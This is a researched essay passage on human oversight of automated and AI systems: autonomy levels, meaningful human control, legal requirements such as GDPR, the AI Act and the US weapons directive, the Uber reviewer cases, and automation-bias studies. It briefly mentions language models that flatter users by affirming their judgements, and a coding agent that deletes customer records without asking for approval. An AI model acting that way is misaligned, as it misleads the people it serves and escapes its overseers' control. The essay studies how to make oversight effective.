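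Johnson and colleagues applied the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest with 26 teams and three tasks. Because a contest compares whole teams, which differ in skill and software, its results can show that the method is workable but not how much it contributed to a team's result. The method also takes time. A radio call is a soft dependency that could save an airliner, but only if the answer arrives before the deadline.

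### High automation with high control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects both to the ten levels and to treating machines as partners. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that the levels led designers to assume that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and recommends designs that are high on both. A surgical robot, for example, can steady and refine a surgeon's movements while the surgeon decides where to cut.

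He doesn't want high human control combined with high automation everywhere. Playing the piano belongs under high human control and low automation, because people do it for the satisfaction of mastering it. Airbags and pacemakers belong under high automation and low control, because they must act before anyone could respond. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that the manual didn't mention and that pilots had not learned to override. A train driver who is free to take a curve at any speed has too much control, and automatic limits can prevent a crash.

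Shneiderman groups defensive weapons with airbags, which suits the last seconds of a Phalanx engagement but not the battery with 20 seconds. An airbag responds to a sudden deceleration that the car can measure directly, whereas the battery has to infer an aircraft's identity and intent, and its operator has some time to test that inference. A designer who classified the battery as "rapid action" would give up that time without checking whether the situation required it.

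The two axes can be independent because a job has several parts. Software could search a large area for aircraft while the operator keeps full control over firing, so the battery would score high on both. Within a single step, such as one shot from a Phalanx gun, more automation can still mean less human control. Asking how much control people have over each function is therefore more useful than giving the whole system one score.

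Shneiderman writes that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and names Johnson and colleagues as suggesting that they are. Part of this dispute is about words, since a tool can also be observable, predictable and directable. The choice of words matters more when something goes wrong, because a crew that calls its software a teammate may find it natural to share the blame with it, although software cannot be held accountable for a death. Engineers could use Johnson and colleagues' design requirements without calling the software a teammate.

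### Who decides that a person is needed?

AI agents have prompted new schemes. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the user's role. An "operator" in their scheme directs the work and asks the agent for help, rather than supervising a running system. A "collaborator" shares the planning and the work, a "consultant" answers the agent's questions, an "approver" agrees to risky steps, and an "observer" can watch the agent and stop it. They treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. For example, a company can have an agent that is able to rewrite its whole database but still require the agent to get permission for each change.

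Someone using a coding agent might be a consultant when it asks which database to use and an approver when it asks to delete old files. As an approver, she depends on the agent to stop and ask when it should. If it doesn't recognise that a harmless-looking command will delete customer records, it won't ask, and she won't have the chance to refuse.

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) divides work in companies into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with optional controls after the decision and after the execution. A person or an AI system can own this loop, or they can share it. The choice depends on what the company knows and on the problem, including how routine it is, how clear its goals are, how many solutions are possible and how much harm a mistake would do.

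Marx and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, a factory checks car parts for paint flaws. When a part arrives, a model decides whether the paint is sound, and the line sorts the part accordingly. They give the whole loop to the AI because the factory has thousands of past examples and mistakes cost little. When a new kind of part arrives, the AI still decides and sorts, but a person checks its work. In the second case, a company must choose where to build a factory. The decision is rare and costly to reverse, and the relevant knowledge is scattered across statistics, logistics models and political reports, so the AI screens locations and challenges the managers' reasoning.

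They doubt that an AI could handle the whole factory decision, partly because they think it cannot reason logically. That is no longer a good reason in late 2026. The cost of a mistake and the need to deal with the people affected are better reasons. This is a position paper with two illustrations, so it provides no evidence that companies do better when they divide work this way.

Its most useful addition is the trigger, the event that prompts a person to step in. The air-defence operator is prompted only when the software flags an aircraft, so requiring her approval doesn't help when the software mistakes an attacker for an airliner. To catch that mistake, somebody would have to look at aircraft the software didn't flag, perhaps by checking a random sample in quiet periods.

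Marx and colleagues have an "orchestrator", either a person or an AI, assign each task. They also want systems to check their own knowledge for gaps and request human help when they find one. This would work for a car part that matches nothing in the records, but not if the software mistook a medical flight for an attacker with high confidence, because it would find no gap to report. If the orchestrator is an AI, the problem of who frames the choice returns, since a machine selects which questions reach a person.

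In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano propose five levels for military AI and a human role for each. Operators check and interpret the outputs of "assistive" AI, and with "advisory" AI they also question its assumptions. Under "supervisory" autonomy, people must review the system at set points and can intervene there. Under "conditional" autonomy, the system chooses and acts within an approved mission, so people exercise their authority mainly in design and authorisation. At the highest level, people rely on testing before deployment and on limits in doctrine. Annett and Giordano argue that danger comes more from weak human engagement than from autonomy, but their essay is an opinion piece with no data to show which matters more.

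They also write that the US directive on autonomous weapons mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI systems, but the directive only calls for "appropriate" human judgement.

Their own proposal combines compulsory human checkpoints, transparent outputs and logs that others can audit. People would be more involved in high-risk situations, and machines could have more autonomy, with safeguards, in time-sensitive ones. The air-defence battery's situation is both high-risk and time-sensitive, so the two rules conflict. With four minutes' warning, the crew has time for a checkpoint and a call to the civil controllers. On a ship with a Phalanx gun, the last useful checkpoint is the decision to switch the gun to automatic.

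## When is a person's involvement meaningful?

A human checkpoint protects people only if the person there can recognise a mistake and stop it. This standard is usually called "meaningful human control", which means that people have real influence over what a system does and can fairly be held responsible for it. The phrase spread through the debate on autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out what it required. Philosophers have since proposed tests for it, and lawmakers have written similar demands into rules on data protection, AI and weapons.

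### Reasons and responsibility

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to good reasons for acting differently, and if that process is their own. A man whose fear of open spaces stops him from helping someone in the street fails the first condition, because even a reason he accepts doesn't move him, while a victim of brainwashing fails the second. But someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she chose to rely on the coin.

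Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to people and machines that act together. The first becomes "tracking", which requires the whole system, operator included, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the facts were different. The air-defence commander wants to destroy attackers and spare airliners, so the battery tracks his reasons only if it would not fire on an airliner.

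A good record doesn't prove that a system's decisions depend on the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photos it was trained on had snow in them. Air-defence software could make the same kind of mistake by treating every aircraft outside the timetable as hostile. Its classifications would be correct until an airliner ran late and was classified as hostile.

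The operator can improve the tracking. In the earlier invented exercise, operators caught more wrong labels with the evidence-only display, which made the battery respond better to the reason for sparing airliners. Changing the surroundings can help too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists, and the authorities could likewise move the airliners' corridor away from the battery.

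The second condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person's responsibility may go back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but he is responsible for drinking when he knew he would drive. In the battery, the person could be the commander who switched the system on. The same person must understand both things. If the programmers know that the software mislabels late airliners but think its use is the commander's business, and the commander accepts responsibility but thinks the software is reliable, nobody meets the condition.

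A battery can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the commander knows about the fault, expects to be held responsible for any disaster, and switches the battery on anyway because he has no other defence and hopes the airliners will be on time. Its actions trace to him, but it would still fire on a late airliner that he wants to spare. Now suppose a software update happens to remove the fault, but nobody can understand how the new version works. The battery tracks his reasons, but its actions no longer trace to anyone who understands it. The first battery is more dangerous today, but the next update could make the second just as dangerous without anyone knowing why.

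Neither test requires the operator to have a say. A system can track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, so a car that keeps to the speed limit against its driver's wishes may still be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a deliberately unlawful attack as passing both tests if the commander knows that the weapon can't follow the laws of war and the weapon does what he wants. This is hard to reconcile with their demand that a system respond to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances", which surely include the laws of war. Their account is more useful for finding where control has broken down than for deciding whether a particular person has agency.

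### What the operator needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) look at the individual instead. They see the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. The air-defence operator has it if a launch requires her approval, but not if the console stops accepting refusals before she decides. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to matter "pseudo-options", and give a broken stop button as an example.

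Epistemic access means knowing enough to see the risk and how to avert it. The operator doesn't need perfect knowledge, but she needs a source of information besides the radar and its label, such as an open line to the civil controllers.

Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through. A reflex can count, so someone who slams a stop button milliseconds before a factory robot hits a worker still has self-control. But an operator may lack it in the ninth hour of a night shift, since few people can keep their attention on a screen where nothing happens.

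A person has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. An operator who approves everything because holding fire leads to harder questions lacks them, however well informed she is. Employers can create this problem by accident. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness, two duties that may conflict. They also warn that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output pass if they doubt they could justify rejecting it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers can't keep out people with bad motives, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

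In this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. How much power or knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the situation, and Sterz and colleagues regard this vagueness as a strength. But it also makes it easy to judge what was sufficient by the outcome. If an operator stops a mistaken launch, people can conclude that she knew enough, and if she fails to stop it, that she may not have known enough. An army could avoid this by setting a standard in advance, such as requiring crews to catch nine out of ten late airliners in surprise exercises.

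The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same system. An officer who sets a Phalanx gun to automatic on the open sea may understand what it will do and accept responsibility for it, so the gun can pass both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tests. The sailor at the off switch has no time to judge individual shots, and so doesn't meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for overseeing them. The gun can still be acceptable because the officer exercised control earlier, but the navy shouldn't claim that the sailor oversees each shot.

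*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly: people are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control then depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level, so the commander may be in control of the airfield's defence even if the operator isn't in control of a launch. The definition also draws attention to whether anyone can change a goal once the system is running. If unscheduled evacuation flights start arriving at noon, somebody has to be able to replace the plan that treats every unscheduled aircraft as a threat. The definition can't replace tracing, because it doesn't establish who should answer for a mistake.

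### Who takes the blame

Organisations sometimes hold people responsible without giving them the power or knowledge to make this fair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares these people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect its passengers. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that attention to those errors obscured automation's role in them.

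The air-defence operator is easy to blame if the battery destroys an airliner. The log will record the second she pressed "approve", but not the engineers who chose the criteria for "hostile" or the officer who decided that a line to the civil controllers cost too much. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, she isn't morally responsible for the deaths if she had no way of knowing what the aircraft was.

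People in this position may not feel fully responsible either. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. But the moral crumple zone depends on how investigators, courts and the public see the overseer, and they may blame her even if she feels little responsibility.

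There is still a case for naming a responsible person whose influence is small. The victims then have someone to question, and the organisation can't simply blame the computer. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may pay more attention, though they may also feel more stress. Someone who must answer for the results also has a reason to demand better equipment. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who list several roles people may have besides catching errors, including justifying decisions, providing accountability and slowing the process down.

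The strength of this argument depends on whom the organisation names. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot has a duty before take-off to check, or have others check, whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have done this and didn't, he may be responsible for a later collision because of that failure. If engineers or inspectors let him down in ways he couldn't have discovered, the responsibility moves to them. Designers have to make such checks possible.

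The operator could make a similar check at the start of her shift and find that she has no line to the civil controllers. If she can refuse to go on duty without one, it is reasonable to name her. If she can only report the problem, the army should name whoever received her report and kept the battery running. A named person may have little influence over each launch, but they need real influence over the conditions the operator works in.

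### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

The tests so far mostly concern one person and one machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that this is too narrow because professionals gain part of their expertise from dealing with other people. On this view, a reviewer's ability to oversee a system depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people its decisions affect. For example, a new operator might learn from a colleague that airliners often run late in winter, and a developer who sat through a shift might notice that the software gives operators no way to check for delays.

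Banks worries that AI will weaken these relationships. A professional who gets a confident answer from a machine has less reason to ask a colleague, and may become less tolerant of criticism. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. Those results concern people who consult chatbots, so it is only a plausible guess that professional reviewers would react the same way.

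Managers also matter because they decide how many cases a reviewer handles and what happens to someone who disagrees with the system. Crick credits the legal scholar Johann Laux with shifting attention from the reviewer to the institution, whose incentives and capacity determine whether oversight is meaningful. The people affected often have information that the system and its reviewer lack. A driver whom software flags for fraud may have an innocent explanation for an odd route. An airliner's passengers can't speak for themselves in 20 seconds, but their pilot can speak for them if someone calls him.

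### What the law asks of a reviewer

Four sets of rules put some version of this standard into law or official policy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, limits fully automated decisions about people. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of that article, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applicants. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons. None of the four gives the person a minimum time.

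| Rule | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | How much time they must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, as EU guidelines interpret it | All the relevant data | Change the decision, with the authority and competence to do so | Not stated |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Not stated | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or intervene afterwards if the affected person asks | Not stated |
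| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the risk of automation bias | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely | Not stated |
| US directive 3000.09 | The system's status, through an interface that trained operators can readily understand | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force, and switch functions on and off | No minimum, though engagements must fit the time frame that commanders and operators intended |

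### Uber's reviewers in court

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent, but it must then still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Because the ban covers only solely automated decisions, a company can avoid it by adding a human reviewer, so it matters what counts as one. In a Dutch case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) explains that under EU guidelines the reviewer's part must not be merely symbolic.

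Four Uber drivers went to court in the Netherlands after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, software flagged possible fraud and Uber closed an account only if two members of its risk team agreed. The first court accepted this as human involvement. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that it was not enough for three of the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber's internal rules required the reviewers to consider facts beyond the software's findings, but that Uber could not explain to the court how they had influenced the decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber had not shown that the reviewers' work was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

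The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible to the court that a person had really intervened. An interview is imperfect evidence, since a reviewer can hold one without having the power to change the result, or study a file carefully without holding one. But it gives the reviewer information that didn't come from the software, and it leaves evidence of the review that a click doesn't. Uber could also have shown how often its reviewers cleared drivers whom the software had flagged.

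The court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision applies only when the decision is fully automated. So the fourth driver, who had received more human attention, had a weaker claim to an explanation. Metikoš criticises this reading, pointing out that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and that Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020.

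The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The law on automated decisions can therefore apply to the scoring even when a person makes the final decision about the loan.

A separate complaint about Uber led to a much larger penalty. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart fined the company €824.99 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud and low customer ratings. More than 170 drivers had joined the original complaint. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it didn't have to decide how much involvement would have been enough. Hennis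 reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026) that the authority says the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that the latest case began in September 2026, when a foundation called Stichting WIE International brought a collective action over how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The foundation's summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that software makes these decisions with no human intervention. The foundation's economists estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch sample ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. Uber categorically rejects the allegations.

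If the court agrees with the foundation, adding a reviewer to each decision would be impractical. Suppose a company prices a million rides a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each. The company would need about 350 people working full eight-hour shifts, and they would learn very little in ten seconds. People could do more by setting the pricing rules, checking their effects on drivers' incomes and dealing with complaints. That may be meaningful control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, but it isn't obviously human involvement in each decision, which is what Article 22 is about.

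### Britain's new rules

The UK's new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The law also relaxes the restriction on solely automated decisions, generally allowing organisations to make significant ones if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

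In many British cases, a person will first review a decision only after it has taken effect. That could work for a refused loan, since the applicant can ask a person to reconsider it. It helps much less when a driver can't pay the rent while waiting for an answer. In air defence, the same arrangement would mean reviewing launches after the missiles had hit.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that the presence of a person in the loop is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement". Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, reports that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that they need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. Both additions matter to the air-defence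 operator, who could reach an independent view by calling the civil controllers and still be too late to act on it. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government and doesn't change the law.

### The AI Act and the US directive

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed of the four rules. Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applicants. The loan officer should be able to learn that the scores are unreliable for, say, people who have recently moved to the country, and she should know that people tend to follow scores too readily. She must be able to reject a score. The software's provider has to make this possible, and Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

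McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says who this person is or how companies should comply. That is slightly unfair, given what Article 26 requires of the bank, but the Act does leave much of the job undefined. If the loan officer has 400 applications to review in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. A court might well decide that this isn't effective oversight, but the Act sets no numerical standard for it. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But a second person helps only if both of them do some checking, as the case of Uber's two reviewers showed.

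None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act does not cover the air-defence operator, because it exempts systems for purely military use.

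She would have to rely on rules like the US directive, which demands "appropriate" human judgement. The directive also requires commanders and operators to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, but it does not require them to approve each shot. This reflects a disagreement among specialists that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Some, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, think that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that a commander can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures when deciding where and how to use a weapon.

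Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come from earlier decisions, but doubt that existing procedures guarantee it. They cite the lawyer Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, which includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, and how well the operators' training has prepared them. A general who knew all this about the battery might be able to exercise appropriate judgement in advance, while one who had read only the manufacturer's summary probably couldn't, but the word "appropriate" doesn't provide a clear way to tell these cases apart.

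### Can a rule about people excuse a bad system?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks that these policies may do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. According to Green, all of them are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, but most research suggests that they can't do so reliably.

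His second objection follows from the first. If reviewers can't catch a system's errors, a promise of human review makes the system look safer than it is. An agency may then adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the official who approved the decision, making that official the crumple zone Elish describes.

Whether the rule does more harm than good depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year about benefits. Its caseworkers get 2,000 wrong, and a new algorithm would get 4,000 wrong. Reviewers catch 1,200 of the algorithm's errors, which leaves 2,800. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewers prevent 1,200 mistakes. If it would have kept its caseworkers without the promise of review, the rule leads to 800 more mistakes. Green's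 argument is strongest in the second situation, but a low catch rate alone isn't enough to tell which situation an agency is in.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, and that good design can help. They describe a method in which the machine produces a set of answers that has a chosen probability, say 95 per cent, of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks from them. In some tasks, people did better when choosing from such a set. However, the guarantee holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble the old ones. If the only answer in a set is wrong, the machine still acts on it without anyone checking.

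Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. A benefits claimant may want to explain her circumstances to someone who can make an exception, even if that person is no better than the software at spotting its mistakes. Green's evidence is less damaging to the case for this kind of review, but the rule should then state the reviewer's purpose, and the agency shouldn't advertise the reviewer as a safeguard against errors.

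The Uber rulings also count somewhat against him. They show that a court can reject a reviewer as an excuse, at least when it makes the company prove what the reviewer did. But the three drivers had to go to an appeal court to get that result, which most people who lose an account or a benefit won't do.

Green doesn't want algorithms to run without people. He proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval. This could become a formality too, if those who approve the algorithm rely only on the agency's account of how well it performs. Secrecy would make public review difficult for an air-defence battery, though a parliamentary committee with security clearance might review the case instead. The committee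 could ask the army to insert wrong labels into exercises without warning the crews, and to report how many the operators caught within 20 seconds.

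## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

An army can plant wrong labels in its exercises to measure how often its operators reject them. It should also measure how often they reject correct labels, because a reviewer can make a correct decision wrong. Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on both rates and on how accurate the machine is without review.

### The arithmetic of review

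Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects its wrong answers at rate *c* and wrongly overrides its right answers at rate *f*. Together they get a case right if the machine was right and she left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and she put it right. Their joint accuracy is therefore:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The machine alone would score a. Review improves on that only if the reviewer fixes more errors, (1 − a)c, than she introduces, af. This requires c/f to be greater than a/(1 − a), the odds that the machine is right.

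The table shows how a hypothetical reviewer would affect the results of 1,000 cases. She corrects 40 per cent of the machine's errors (c = 0.40) and overrides only 3 per cent of its correct answers (f = 0.03), so c/f is about 13.

| | Machine right 80% of the time | Machine right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the machine is right | 4 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Errors she corrects | 80 of 200 | 20 of 50 |
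| Right answers she spoils | 24 of 800 | 28.5 of 950 |
| Joint accuracy | 85.6% | 94.15% |

She is equally skilled in both columns, but with the better machine she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. At these rates, she stops being useful once the machine is right about 93 per cent of the time. If it were right 99 per cent of the time, she would do more harm than good if she overrode more than about one correct answer in 250.

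A reviewer who approves everything has c = 0 and f = 0, and leaves the machine's accuracy unchanged. A reviewer who decides by coin toss has c = f = 0.5, and improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong more often than right. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical will probably raise both rates, so it can easily reduce accuracy.

The formula doesn't account for tasks with many possible answers, such as diagnosis, where a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. It also doesn't account for changes in c and f, which are unlikely to stay fixed as machines improve. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, and the errors a good machine still makes may be in cases that people also find hard.

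Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the second column described the air-defence battery, the software would be right about 950 of the 1,000 aircraft it labels hostile, and the operator would save 20 harmless aircraft and let 28 or 29 attackers through. Her review would make the battery less accurate, but it would still be worth having if destroying a harmless aircraft is more than about 1.4 times as bad as letting an attacker through. With the first column's figures, she would save 80 harmless aircraft and let 24 attackers through, which would make the battery more accurate. But her review would do more harm than good if letting an attacker through is more than about 3.3 times as bad as destroying a harmless aircraft, as it might be if one attacker could kill far more people than a harmless aircraft carries.

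### Radiologists and planted errors

Experiments with planted errors give a rough idea of c and f in practice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

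| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall accuracy, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column shows the formula's result for these rates, with a = 0.70 because 28 of the 40 suggestions were right. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, and only the very experienced radiologists scored higher, by a small margin.

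*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, gives reasons not to apply these figures directly to hospitals. The AI was simulated, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and the radiologists' decisions affected no patients. The figures also compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them.

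Experience seems to have protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries of the brain. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without the AI. Nine readers are too few to establish how much experience is enough.

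A machine can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something it should. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. They did worse with the AI even though they could see every image, unlike the air-defence operator, who sees only the aircraft that the software flags.

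Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reports, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI could consult a language model on six written cases. Those who received advice with serious errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the normal advice. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether the course reduced the harm. The problem may not be limited to machines. The same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

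### Judging before seeing the advice

An obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96 per cent accurate. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they answered, while the other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing it.

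The researchers made the AI less accurate as the study went on. Its recommendations were right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then for 60 per cent, 50 per cent and none. In the last ten, the picture on the screen didn't match the sound, which gave participants another clue that something was broken.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. Participants did not meet the first definition while the AI was good, because they scored below its 90 per cent accuracy. They did not meet the second once the AI deteriorated, because they scored below the unaided answers that half of them had given.

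These results allow a rough estimate of c and f. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants' accuracy there, 58 per cent, is their correction rate (c). If they corrected the single error in the first block at the same rate, their 81 per cent accuracy in that block implies that they rejected about 16 per cent of the correct recommendations (f). The ratio c/f is therefore less than 4, but it must exceed 9 for reviewers to improve on a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time.

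Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Their unaided answers were as accurate as before, but their confidence in those answers had fallen, and it fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

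This was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The doctor alone is right in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2 per cent of cases, and the AI alone in 0.20 × 0.96 = 19.2 per cent, so when they disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that the AI is right. A doctor who makes her own judgement first can see that she disagrees with the AI, but to decide which of them is right she also needs to know how reliable the AI is now. She can hardly work that out from ten heart sounds. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to do so because they can monitor results across many patients.

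The experiment was artificial in some ways. The AI always declined in the same order, and participants knew little about the patients apart from the recordings. Other tasks may give different results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI that gave either the first or the second opinion. The AI then wrote a synthesis showing where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, against 75 per cent with conventional resources.

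In that trial, the AI often echoed the clinician when it answered second, despite instructions to reason independently, according to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it went second and 3 per cent when it went first. Its agreement may therefore repeat the clinician's opinion rather than independently confirm it.

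### Better than the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

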